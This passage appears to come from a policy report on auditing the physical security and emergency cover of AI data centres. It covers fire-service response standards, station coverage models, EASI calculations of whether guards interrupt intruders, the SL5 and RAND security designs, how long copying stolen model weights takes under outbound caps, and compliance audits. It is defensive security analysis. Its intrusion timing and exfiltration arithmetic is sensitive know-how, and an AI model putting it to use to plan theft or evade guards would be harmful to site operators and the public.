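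Response times don't include delays before anyone calls the emergency services, such as the five minutes an operator's staff might spend investigating a smoke alarm before they call the fire service.

NFPA expects departments to meet each turnout and travel target on at least 90 per cent of calls. A department that does so could still meet both targets on only 80 per cent of calls, if its slow turnouts and slow drives happened on different calls. An auditor should therefore ask for the spread of total response times as well as the result for each stage.

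### How many firefighters, and how soon

NFPA 1710 sets maximum travel-time targets of four minutes for the first engine, six for a second crew of at least four people, and eight for the full first response, or just over ten if the building is a high-rise. The full response is 16 firefighters for a two-storey house of 2,000 square feet, 27 for a shopping centre of up to 196,000 square feet, and 42 for a high-rise. The standard gives no figure for data centres. It requires only that buildings more hazardous than the house get a larger response, so the auditor has to choose a number and justify it.

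The minimum crew for each engine is four, or five in isolated areas and six in areas with high-hazard buildings. NFPA's examples of high-hazard buildings include refineries and explosives plants but not data centres. Its definition covers buildings whose contents give them "large fire potential", which could describe a hall full of batteries, but the local authority decides whether a building qualifies.

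The full response also takes longer when the alarm is a single automatic signal that nobody has confirmed, because NFPA 1710 requires only one crew of four to investigate it. At Hazel, that crew would reach the equipment after 16 minutes and 39 seconds. If it then called for the full response, the last crew could arrive at the gate about 26 minutes after the first alarm, even if it met its turnout and travel targets. Operators can avoid much of this delay by having trained staff confirm a fire by telephone.

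A department may count crews from neighbouring services towards its targets. Under automatic aid, these crews set out at the first alarm, but under mutual aid they wait for a request. A map doesn't show this difference, so the auditor should add the wait for the request to each mutual aid crew's travel time. Long distances can delay these crews further, as *Capacity at Risk* (Melin and Vetter, 2025) reports from rural North Dakota.

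NFPA 1710 also requires each department to give its local authority a written report every year on where it doesn't meet the standard and the likely consequences, though NFPA can't enforce the standard. Such a report could save an auditor much of the work, but it draws on past incidents, so it may contain little about a campus that opened last year.

Many remote sites depend on volunteer firefighters, who come under a different standard, NFPA 1720. Local authorities use a table in the standard to set targets for staffing and response time. The table is for a low-hazard building such as a 2,000-square-foot house, according to *NFPA 1720 and 1911 Standards*, a summary from Yolo County, California. *NFPA 1720*, an article in the fire service magazine Firehouse, says that the table first appeared in 2004 and that a 2010 study of mobilisation times supported its targets. Such a study can show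 that crews can meet a target, but not that a large building will survive if they do. A volunteer department could therefore meet its standard and still be much too small for a training site.

NFPA has since merged the two standards with two others, on fire prevention and on running a fire service, to form NFPA 1750. The *Standard for the Organization and Deployment of Fire Suppression Operations* (2025), as it is titled, keeps separate chapters for career and volunteer departments. An auditor should check the 2020 figures against this edition before using them.

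NFPA 1710 sets targets for medical crews but not for police. Its station-based method would suit police poorly because patrol cars are often on the road when a call comes in. The local force's record of how long officers took to reach urgent calls near the site, broken down by time of day, is a better guide, though a quiet rural area may have too few such calls for a reliable estimate. The target for police response can be based on how long barriers and guards could delay an intruder.

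### The maximal covering model

Planners who have to decide where to build stations often use a model from 1974. In the model that Church and ReVelle, in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, set out, a planner can afford a fixed number of stations and wants as many people as possible to live within a chosen distance of one:

Maximise z = Σ aᵢyᵢ, summed over all i in I

subject to:

Σ xⱼ ≥ yᵢ for every i in I, summed over all j in Nᵢ

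Σ xⱼ = p, summed over all j in J

xⱼ = 0 or 1 for every j in J, and yᵢ = 0 or 1 for every i in I

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I, i | The set of places that need cover, and one such place |
| J, j | The set of possible station locations, and one such location |
| dᵢⱼ | The shortest distance, or travel time, between place i and location j |
| S | The greatest distance or time at which a place still counts as covered |
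| Nᵢ | The locations close enough to cover place i, meaning those with dᵢⱼ ≤ S |
| aᵢ | The population of place i |
| xⱼ | 1 if there is a station at location j, otherwise 0 |
| yᵢ | 1 if place i is covered, otherwise 0 |
| p | The number of stations |
| z | The total population covered |

Under the first constraint, a place can count as covered only if at least one station is within the limit S. The second fixes the number of stations. A planner can set a stricter S for a hospital than for a barn.

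An audit uses the same model, but the stations already exist, so the auditor sets xⱼ to 1 wherever there is a station and to 0 everywhere else. The map then determines each yᵢ, and the sum of aᵢ(1 − yᵢ) gives the total left uncovered. The auditor calculates this total once, for the existing stations, instead of searching, as a planner would, for the arrangement that minimizes it.

The planner's version of the calculation helps to explain why remote places often end up without cover. Church and ReVelle tested the model on a network of 55 places with 640 inhabitants and five stations. When everyone had to be within 15 units of a station, at most 354 people could be within 10 units. Without that requirement, 609 people could be within 10 units, but 12 people in four places were more than 15 units away. On a smaller network, eight stations covered 90 per cent of the population, but covering everyone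 took 12 stations.

A planner who counts residents may think it worthwhile to leave 12 people with slow cover so that 255 more can have fast cover. A training site in open country has hardly any residents, so it could easily be left with slow cover too, however valuable its contents. An audit of AI sites should therefore use a measure of importance, rather than population, as the value of aᵢ.

### When crews are busy

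The 1974 model treats every crew as always available. Daskin (1983), in *A Maximum Expected Covering Location Model*, extended it to allow for crews that are already dealing with another call. If k crews can reach a site in time and each is busy with probability q, the chance that at least one is free is:

1 − qᵏ

If each of three crews is busy with probability q = 0.3, independently of the others, a site that needs one crew has a 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent, chance of finding one free. If the site needs all three, the chance is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The chance that at least r of k crews are free is the sum, for every n from r to k, of C(k, n)(1 − q)ⁿqᵏ⁻ⁿ, where C(k, n) is the number of ways to choose n crews from k.

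| Crews the site needs, out of three in reach | Chance that enough are free if q = 0.3 | Chance if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 97% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% |

All three rows are for the same map. A site that needs three crews and has exactly three in reach is much less well covered than a house next door that needs one. At q = 0.3, the site would need six crews in reach to have a better than 90 per cent chance that three are free.

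A q of 0.3 is realistic for ambulances, which Erkut and colleagues say are typically busy at least 30 per cent of the time. A full-time fire crew in a quiet county may have far fewer calls. For volunteers, though, q should also include the hours when too few of them are close enough to respond, so it could be high even where fires are rare.

The calculation assumes that crews are busy independently of one another, which is often untrue because a single large fire can occupy every crew in the area. Suppose the three crews were always busy at the same times, for 30 per cent of the year. The chance that at least one is free would fall from 97 to 70 per cent, but the chance that all three are free would rise from 34 to 70 per cent. Assuming independence can therefore overstate cover for a site that needs one crew and understate it for a site that needs all three.

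A more serious problem arises when the cause of an emergency at the site also keeps the crews busy elsewhere. During a wildfire or a severe storm, q might be 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the chance that all three crews are free would be about 6 per cent. An auditor who uses the annual average for q would overestimate that chance.

Daskin's model also gives every crew the same chance of being busy, wherever its station is. *Maximal expected covering location problem. Revisited* relaxed these assumptions by adding a queueing model, which simulates how calls compete for crews, and found that its coverage estimates differed from Daskin's. *The Maximum Availability Location Problem* instead counts a place as covered only if the chance of finding a free crew within the time limit reaches a chosen level, such as 90 per cent. This would suit a very important site, although Erkut and colleagues object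 that there is no clear way to choose a level that matches the targets ambulance services use.

### What the corrections are worth

Erkut and colleagues measured the effect of these corrections with data from the ambulance service in Edmonton, Canada. The data included average travel times from 16 stations to 180 points around the city, and each point's share of demand. The researchers used five models to assign between one and 25 ambulances to the stations, then estimated each arrangement's coverage with a more realistic queueing model.

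With ten ambulances, the basic covering model's arrangement reached 70.2 per cent of urgent demand in time. The arrangement from the best model, which allowed for both busy ambulances and variable travel times, reached 84.5 per cent. With 25 ambulances, the best model's arrangement reached 94.8 per cent, while the basic model's still reached 70.2 per cent. The comparison at 25 ambulances exaggerates the difference, because an eleventh ambulance adds nothing under the basic model's assumptions and the extra vehicles go unused.

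Across all fleet sizes, the basic model's coverage averaged 19.1 per cent below the best result. Allowing only for variable travel times cut this shortfall to 4.9 per cent, and allowing only for busy ambulances cut it to 2.5 per cent. These figures are model estimates, not observed response times. An auditor with time for only one correction should probably allow for busy crews. Most ambulance calls need only one vehicle, but a serious fire at a data centre needs several crews at once, so busy crews should matter even more there.

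### Turning gaps into a priority list

To decide which gaps to close first, an auditor can multiply the size of each gap by the importance of the site:

gap score = importance × share of the required firefighters who can't arrive within the time limit

Suppose that Damson, Elder and Fir, the invented sites from the previous section, each need 20 firefighters. Eight can reach Damson within 10 minutes, and all 20 can be there within 15. Within 10 minutes, 12 can reach Elder and four can reach Fir, but no more can reach either site within 15.

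The two measures of importance are the cost of the site and the loss of service in hospital-hours. The cost was $34 billion for Damson, $11 billion for Elder and $6 billion for Fir. The loss of service was 10 hospital-hours for Damson, 2,880 for Elder and 0 for Fir.

| Site | Firefighters missing at 15 min | Firefighters missing at 10 min | Score by cost, 15 min | Score by cost, 10 min | Score by service loss, 15 min | Score by service loss, 10 min |
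|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damson | 0% | 60% | 0 | 20.4 | 0 | 6 |
| Elder | 40% | 40% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Fir | 80% | 80% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

When sites are ranked by cost with a 15-minute limit, Fir comes first and Damson isn't on the list. Shortening the limit to 10 minutes puts Damson first by a wide margin, although no station, road or crew has changed. Ranking by service loss instead removes Fir, which has the largest shortage of firefighters, because a fire there wouldn't interrupt any hospital. Only Elder is on the list in every case. If the auditor can't settle on one time limit or one measure of importance, it makes sense to run several combinations and look first at sites that, like Elder, appear in all of them.

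The scores help rank sites but don't predict losses. They leave out how likely a fire is and how much damage the missing firefighters would have prevented. They are also calculated as if every crew were free. If Damson's 20 firefighters come in five crews of four, all five are free only 17 per cent of the time when q = 0.3, and 59 per cent when q = 0.1. The map shows no gap for Damson at 15 minutes, but when q = 0.3 the site would not get the response it needs most of the time.

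Once the list exists, the auditor can use the planner's version of the covering model to look for a place to add a station. The auditor keeps the existing stations fixed, uses importance as aᵢ and increases p by one. A computer can try every possible location for a single new station, so the answer is exact within the model. Choosing several stations one after another is less reliable. In 27 test problems, Church and ReVelle found that this method missed the best arrangement more than 60 per cent of the time, although it always achieved at least 90 per cent of the best possible coverage.

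## Testing whether guards can stop an intruder

Guards who arrive after an intruder has finished can only help the investigators, so an auditor can learn little from the guards' response time without comparing it with the time the intruder still needs. Both times start when somebody notices the intruder, so an hour spent cutting through a fence with no sensor gives the guards no extra time to respond.

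In the 1970s, analysts at Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a model around this comparison called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI). It estimates the probability of interruption, which is the chance that guards reach an intruder before the intruder finishes. Bennett (1977) noted that the model would run on a programmable pocket calculator.

### From the alarm to the guards' arrival

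An analyst first chooses a path to the target and divides it into tasks, such as crossing a yard or getting through a locked door. Each task has an average duration and a standard deviation. For a path with one sensor, the method that Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out comes down to multiplying three probabilities:

P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R)

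P(I) is the probability of interruption. P(D) is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder, P(C) the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and P(R) the chance that guards who receive the alarm arrive in time. They arrive in time if the intruder's remaining delay is longer than their response time. If both times follow a bell curve and neither affects the other:

P(R) = Φ((average delay − average response) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

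Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the delay and the response, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Juniper, an invented weight store, has one sensor, which detects 90 per cent of intruders. The alarm reaches the guards 95 per cent of the time. An intruder needs another 8 minutes on average after reaching the sensor, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the guards need 10 minutes to respond, with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the guards arrive 2 minutes after the intruder has finished. The standard deviation of that difference is 3.84 minutes, so P(R) is Φ(−0.52), or about 0.30. The probability of interruption is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.26. If the guards took 5 minutes instead, with a standard deviation of 1.5, P(R) would be 0.86 and the probability of interruption 0.73. The table compares this with other improvements, keeping each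 standard deviation at 30 per cent of its average.

| Juniper's arrangements | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| As described, with a 10-minute response | 0.26 |
| Alarm always reaches the guards | 0.27 |
| Sensor detects 99 per cent of intruders | 0.28 |
| Four more minutes of delay after the sensor | 0.57 |
| Guards respond in 5 minutes | 0.73 |
| Four more minutes of delay and a 5-minute response | 0.82 |

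A better sensor would hardly help Juniper because most alarms come too late. Moving the existing sensor outwards, to where the intruder still has 12 minutes to go, would help as much as adding four minutes of barriers if it worked equally well there, but sensors near a fence also have to cope with animals and weather. However fast the guards are, the probability can't exceed 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, unless Juniper improves detection or communication.

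With several sensors, EASI multiplies the chance that each one raises the first alarm by the chance that guards would then arrive in time, and adds the results to get the probability of interruption. In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur passes three sensors that detect 30, 97 and 97 per cent of intruders. Guards arrive in 4 minutes on average, and the alarm reaches them 90 per cent of the time. The probability of interruption is 0.35. The two better sensors add little because the saboteur needs only 3.6 more minutes after the second sensor and six seconds after the third. Improving the first sensor's detection rate to 80 per cent raises the probability to 0.75, while halving the response time instead raises it to 0.91.

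*Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, shows that a security improvement can add little once others are in place. The intruder's path takes 320 seconds and the guards respond in 146, yet the probability that they interrupt the intruder is 0.54. The intruder spends most of the first half of the path where the chance of detection is 1 per cent at each step. Students have to find the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm would still leave the guards enough time on average. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds moves that point closer to the target and raises the probability to 0.88. Barriers that add two minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. Adding an extra fence sensor after these changes leaves it at 0.99.

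### What the model takes for granted

EASI treats the guards' response time and the intruder's remaining delay as independent, but snow could lengthen both. If the two times had a correlation of 0.5, Juniper's probability of interruption would fall from 0.26 to 0.20 with a 10-minute response and rise from 0.73 to 0.79 with a 5-minute one. The error is small here, but it can go in either direction, so an auditor can't correct for it with a standard allowance.

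Communication failures can do more damage because the calculation assumes that each sensor has an independent chance of alerting the guards. If the alarm line or the control room has failed, having ten sensors instead of one does not make an alert more likely to reach them.

Guards who interrupt an intruder may still fail to stop them. Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards who arrive can at least delay the intruder until reinforcements come, and leave the question of how large the force must be to other methods. Sandia's exercise therefore multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that the guards win the confrontation. If Juniper's faster guards, whose probability of interruption is 0.73, would win 70 per cent of confrontations, they would stop about 51 per cent of intruders (0.73 × 0.70).

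The calculation covers one path at a time, and an intruder who knows the site may choose a path that the analyst never considered. A good score for the main entrance therefore means little if a loading bay scores 0.2. Employees are harder to assess because someone with a valid pass may get through the doors without being delayed or setting off a sensor. EASI can include the chance that a guard spots a false pass, but if someone misuses a real one, there is little delay or detection to measure.

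The inputs may be less reliable than the equations. *Path Analysis* advises taking standard deviations from both test data and practical experience, and nearly all the deviations in its table are about 30 per cent of the average. *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2013) criticises the usual way of estimating delay, which adds up the times for each task with little regard to uncertainty. Analysts then cut those times, often to unrealistic levels, to allow for a highly capable attacker. The resulting estimates are cautious, but a site that relies on them may spend heavily on barriers when a faster guard force would have done more.

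### Five minutes or fifteen

EASI doesn't set a target response time for weight stores. The SL5 task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is one possible standard. Its first draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026, applies American rules for classified rooms to AI sites. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, so that developers could reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029.

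Under the draft, any machine with network access to protected weights must be inside a Red Zone. A Red Zone is built to the applicable parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705, the rules for rooms that hold the American government's sensitive compartmented information. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and every entrance has a vestibule with interlocking doors. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

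Under ICD 705, guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm in a room with open storage, where secret material is accessible outside a container. They have 15 minutes in a room with closed storage, where staff lock everything in approved containers before they leave. The draft adopts both limits and substitutes protected AI models and secrets for classified information, but it doesn't specify which limit applies to weights on a running machine.

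The 5-minute limit seems to fit a training cluster better, though this is an inference and not a rule in the draft. A cluster runs day and night, so its operators can't lock the weights in a safe every evening. Thiergart and colleagues also note that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, which makes the processor a target. The draft requires shielded racks, which limit radio emissions, but it doesn't treat them as equivalent to approved containers. The 15-minute limit could still suit encrypted spare drives kept in a safe.

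Better chips could change this. The draft calls for AI chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase their data in response. If independent tests showed that these defences worked, a locked rack of such chips would be more like a container. But chip makers' current commercial designs exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover, according to the draft. Erasing the data also wouldn't stop an intruder who had come to wreck the machines.

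Both limits are adjustable. *ICS 705-1*, the standard that accompanies the directive, lets authorities allow longer response times inside the United States where a site has several layers of security. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) also lets the official who approves a shared room impose the stricter conditions. Under the SL5 draft, that official would be the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

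The rules are looser for ordinary Secret material. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, allows guards 30 minutes to respond to an alarm in a secure room, again provided that the site has layered security. Alternatively, an employee with the right clearance can inspect the room every four hours, so an intruder could have almost four hours alone with the contents.

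EASI shows how much these limits depend on the barriers. With Juniper's 8 minutes of remaining delay, an average response of 5 minutes gives a probability of interruption of 0.73, one of 15 minutes gives 0.07, and one of 30 minutes gives less than 0.01. Juniper would need 24 minutes of delay to get back to 0.73 with a 15-minute response. A strong safe might supply the extra 16 minutes, but an ordinary equipment rack probably wouldn't. An auditor who checks only the response limit could therefore pass a site where guards nearly always arrive too late.

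At a remote site, a 5-minute limit practically rules out relying on police from the nearest town. Even guards on the campus could struggle to arrive in time, because driving across a large campus can take more than half of the five minutes, and they must then enter the building and pass through the interlocking doors meant to slow the intruder. An operator can post guards close to the Red Zone or give them a way to override the doors, though an intruder could also misuse the override.

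### RAND's design for inference centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that would run finished models but not train new ones. The design strictly separates the parts of the system, controls which direction data can move, and uses mathematical proof to check the most sensitive components. It also restricts physical access and keeps the software fixed.

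The design relies on data diodes, network devices whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A firewall restricts traffic with software, which an attacker may be able to change. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains how one-way links can protect a system's secrets or its integrity. A system that can't send information out keeps its secrets even after an attacker takes control of it, and a less trusted system can't corrupt one that receives no information from it.

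An inference centre can't have either guarantee in full, because it has to receive questions and send answers. A diode on the outgoing line would stop an attacker from sending commands back along that line but would still let data leave, so the operator must also control what passes through the diode and how fast.

RAND says that operators could build such centres today with proven technology. This is a change from 2024, when it judged that SL5 was not yet attainable, but the new claim covers a much narrower range of uses. RAND's design restricts software changes and the number of people with access, which makes it a poor fit for training and research. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that the restrictions limit their use elsewhere. It also recommends detailed design work and prototypes, as the claim has not yet been demonstrated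 in a working building.

The SL5 draft is meant to cover training, research and internal use as well. It keeps the most sensitive machines in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that each sit in a single building and run only approved software. Researchers could test less restricted code outside the enclaves, which would preserve some of the freedom they lose under RAND's design but add more connections to defend. Neither proposal has a public record of use at full scale.

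### What guards can't stop

Someone who steals weights over a network may be in another country and never open a door. The time needed depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

copying time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A 2 TB file contains 16 trillion bits. If the thief can use the whole connection and sends the file uncompressed, the copying times are:

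| Outbound speed | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |

Door and fence sensors cannot detect this thief, so P(D) is zero and so is the guards' probability of interruption. This is true although a 5-minute guard response would take less time than even the 27-minute copy. The response has to come from the security engineers who watch the traffic and can cut the connection.

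A cap on outbound speed gives those engineers time to respond, as a thick door does for guards. If they need four hours to notice unusual traffic, rule out an innocent explanation and disconnect the line, a thief copying at 10 Gbit/s will have the whole file long before they finish. A cap of 100 Mbit/s would limit the thief to about 9 per cent of it in that time. The cap therefore matters much more for stopping network theft than how close the guards are.

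Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on data leaving each Weight Enclave, so that it still works if an attacker gets past the other defences or nobody notices the theft. They haven't chosen a figure, and say it should depend on the size of the model and the threat. A cap of about 0.5 Mbit/s would make copying 2 TB take a year. If a token of text takes four bytes, it would allow about 16,000 tokens a second, which might be enough for a few hundred researchers reading answers at once, but not for a popular public service. In the draft, they suggest freeing capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave the enclave.

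The cap has to be low enough for the smallest useful copy of the weights. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size and still run the model, every time in the table would fall by three quarters. The cap also has to cover every route out. IAPS distinguishes between the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels that hide data in other activity. A strict limit on the main network would be little use if the management network had none.

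Under the draft, any transfer over the cap must be made on encrypted physical media. A tighter cap therefore creates more work for guards, who have to protect the drives leaving the building and make sure nobody takes out any other drives. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. Guards also remain the main defence against an intruder who wants to damage equipment or attach a device to it.

### Staged attacks at nuclear plants

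Models like EASI start from estimates of how guards will behave. In a force-on-force test, evaluators try to observe that behavior directly. At American nuclear power plants, a mock attack team tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, while the plant's own guards try to stop it. Both sides usually carry weapons adapted to fire laser pulses, and referees decide who has been hit.

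The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian nuclear regulator, to evaluate plant security with such exercises at least once every three years, to limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results, and to report to Congress every year. The public reports give overall results but don't describe weaknesses at particular plants, so an outsider can't tell from them whether a given plant has a problem.

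Mock attacks can reveal failures that a timeline misses, such as two guards covering the same door because each misunderstood an order. They can also test neutralisation (whether guards can defeat the intruders), which EASI leaves out. But they are artificial in ways that tend to favour the defenders. For safety, the plant must know about an exercise in advance, which gives its managers time to repair equipment and prepare staff. The attackers stop when a referee tells them to, unlike real intruders, and nobody in the exercise fears for their life. The rules also set the size and equipment of the attacking team, so a successful defence is weak evidence that the guards could stop a larger team or one with drones.

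The small number of exercises is also a problem, because a few wins are poor evidence that a guard force has no serious weakness, although a single defeat can reveal one. A force that loses 63 per cent of staged attacks would still have a 5 per cent chance of repelling three out of three. For 12 wins out of 12, the corresponding loss rate is 22 per cent. These figures assume that the attacks are independent and equally difficult, so three exercises in one week with the same guards would give an auditor even less evidence.

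### The intrusion at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists, including an 82-year-old nun, got into Y-12, a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the American government makes and stores material for nuclear weapons (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*). They cut through the perimeter fences, reached the building that holds bomb-grade uranium, and defaced it with spray paint and blood, according to Security Magazine's *Report Blames DOE for Compromised Security Test at Y-12*.

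A month after the breach, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in how guards had responded to alarms. It also found that the site had failed to maintain critical security equipment and had relied too heavily on compensatory measures, temporary substitutes such as extra patrols that are used while equipment is out of order.

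These failures would be hard to see in a timeline model, because P(D) and P(C) describe working equipment and guards who take alarms seriously. Y-12 had fences, sensors and a professional guard force, and an analyst could have rated each of them well. If guards who are used to false alarms ignored half of the real ones, Juniper's probability of interruption at its best response time would fall from 0.73 to about 0.37. An auditor could look for this problem by checking the alarm log for how long guards took to investigate each alarm, how often they went in person, and how long broken sensors went unrepaired.

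Later that year, a federal inspector found a copy of a written security test for Y-12's guards in a guard official's patrol vehicle, the day before a sample of guards was due to take it. Officials suspended the testing and rewrote the questions, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. Security Magazine reported that the questions had circulated widely among the guards. The inspector general's *Special Report* on the leak said that the email sending the test to the site had asked for comments on the questions and lacked detailed instructions for protecting them. It also linked both the leak and the break-in to problems with the government's oversight of the contractors who ran the site.

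A leaked written test is less serious than an intruder beside a uranium store, but it makes the scores unreliable, because guards who had read the questions beforehand could score as well as guards who knew their procedures. The people who run a test should therefore keep its timing and content from the people taking it, as far as safety allows, and should not work for the contractor they are judging.

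New equipment didn't quickly solve Y-12's problems either. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by POGO, a group that monitors government waste and misconduct, describes a later inspector general's report on more than $50 million of improvements. Project managers and outside experts had concluded that the new systems needed extensive re-engineering. Auditors who counted only the money spent or the cameras installed would have reported progress despite these problems.

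### Testing an AI site

No AI company or government agency appears to have published the results of a force-on-force test at a frontier AI site. Companies may run such tests privately, but without published results, outsiders have no measured probability of interruption for any of these sites.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the American government attack strategically important AI systems in "live-fire" exercises every three months. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would be in charge. Their teams would combine physical intrusion with hacking and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's credentials. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Combining the methods makes sense because a real attacker might use a stolen pass to reach a machine and then remove the data over a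 network, and separate tests of the guards and the software could miss the connection. The government would need legal authority to attack private property, and rules to prevent armed guards from mistaking the exercise for a real attack.

Operators can test parts of their defences without a mock battle. They can set off an unannounced alarm on a holiday night and time how long guards take to reach the right door, which is the response time used in EASI. If the standard deviation of these times is 1.5 minutes, 20 drills would give the average to within about 0.7 minutes. Engineers can also try to send out of the network a dummy file of random numbers as large as the real weights. The SL5 draft includes a requirement for tests of this kind, taken from a federal security catalogue, but lets each organisation choose how often to run them.

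## Security standards, inspections and the people available to carry them out

Customers, insurers and regulators usually rely on compliance audits and seldom see the results of guard drills. In an audit, an auditor compares a site with a written list of requirements, or controls. One control might be that only authorised people may enter the server rooms. To check this, the auditor reads the operator's access policy, asks the security manager how staff apply it, and visits the building to see whether the doors lock. The auditor then checks some entries in the access log against the list of authorised people.

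Checking a sample finds common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If 20 per cent of entries broke the rules, an auditor who checked 25 at random would almost certainly find at least one violation. If only 2 per cent did, the auditor would have a 60 per cent chance of finding none. The auditor can also confirm that an alarm procedure exists and that every guard has signed it, but only a drill would show whether the guards follow it at night. An operator can also satisfy every control on the auditor's list and still have gaps in areas the list doesn't mention, such as dealings with the fire service.

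### What the common certificates cover

Data-centre operators often cite ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and independent bodies certify the companies that meet it. SOC 2 is an accountancy firm's report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its high baseline is the set of controls for federal systems whose failure would do severe harm.

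| Document | Main requirements for the building | Requirements involving outside responders |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Secure perimeter, controlled entry, monitoring, protection against fire and flood | Keep in contact with relevant authorities |
| SOC 2 | Entry for authorised people only; protection against environmental hazards if the report covers availability | None specific to fire crews or police |
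| SP 800-53, high baseline | Entry controls, visitor records, intrusion alarms, cameras, fire detection and suppression | Fire alarms must automatically notify the responders that the organisation has named |

None of the three requires an auditor to find out how soon a fire crew would arrive or how many people it would bring. Alder, the invented rural site from the first section, could meet every requirement in the table, with an alarm that alerted the volunteer station as soon as smoke appeared, and still be 14 firefighters short. SP 800-53 includes regular fire inspections by qualified inspectors, but as an optional control outside the high baseline.

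A company's security certificate may not cover the whole company. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company decides which parts of its business to certify and can leave out controls if it justifies the omission. An auditor who receives a certificate should first check that it covers the building in question.

Some operators also advertise a tier. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a Telecommunications Industry Association system that sorts data centres into four tiers, with Tier 4 the most resilient. The tier depends on the building's layout, power, cooling, cabling and spare equipment as well as its safety and physical security, so a high tier is weak evidence that a site is well guarded.

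### Two studies of the standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used standards, including the three in the table, with the needs of a single-owner, single-tenant data centre used to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but that none was designed for AI training.

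Conventional security concentrates on data entering or leaving a building, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, an enormous volume of data moves between the chips, and the hardware that connects them has no comparable inspection point. Training also produces checkpoints, saved copies of the partly trained model that let engineers resume a long run after a failure. These copies are portable, so the storage that holds them belongs on an auditor's list of weight stores. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't protect checkpoints sufficiently.

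On physical security, the analysis found that data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations, the signals that equipment gives off, except at classified sites. None of the six key gaps it identified concerns outside fire crews or police. Because it covers a single-tenant training site, it also leaves out shared buildings and the machines that answer customers' questions, where many copies of weights are kept.

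IAPS drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It found that no standard existed specifically for AI data centres, so its first recommendation was that governments develop one in phases. The first version would contain current best practice, and later ones would be strict enough to stop the most capable states. Governments could then write the standard into purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers. IAPS argues that without intervention companies will probably spend too little on security, because they don't bear all the harm a breach would do to national security or to their competitors.

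The two studies, one a comparison of texts and the other a round of interviews, both found that auditors have no settled list of controls for this kind of building. Neither method can show how many real sites fall short.

The SL5 task force has since drafted a possible list for the most protected sites. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends a quicker route, an overlay, which adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a new setting. The overlay would start from the SP 800-53 high baseline and record where AI clusters need something different. NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, are already taking this approach to AI systems more generally. An overlay would suit auditors who know the original catalogue, but it would have the same gap on outside responders unless someone added a control. A short control could oblige the operator to record each year how long the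 required number of firefighters would take to reach the equipment.

### What AI laws require of a building

The EU's AI Act covers physical security more directly than most AI laws. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they agree to limit physical access to data centres to people who need it and to inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. The developers carry out these inspections themselves. The European Commission's powers are mainly to demand information and evaluate the models.

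California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. A developer might describe its guards there, but the law doesn't set up state inspections of data centres or require anyone to check how far a site is from a fire station.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, lets national authorities inspect important companies on site, including large data-centre providers. However, its definition of a data-centre service excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own use. A developer that trains models in its own data centre could therefore avoid inspection as a data-centre provider, while a company that rents out a data centre with the same machines could not.

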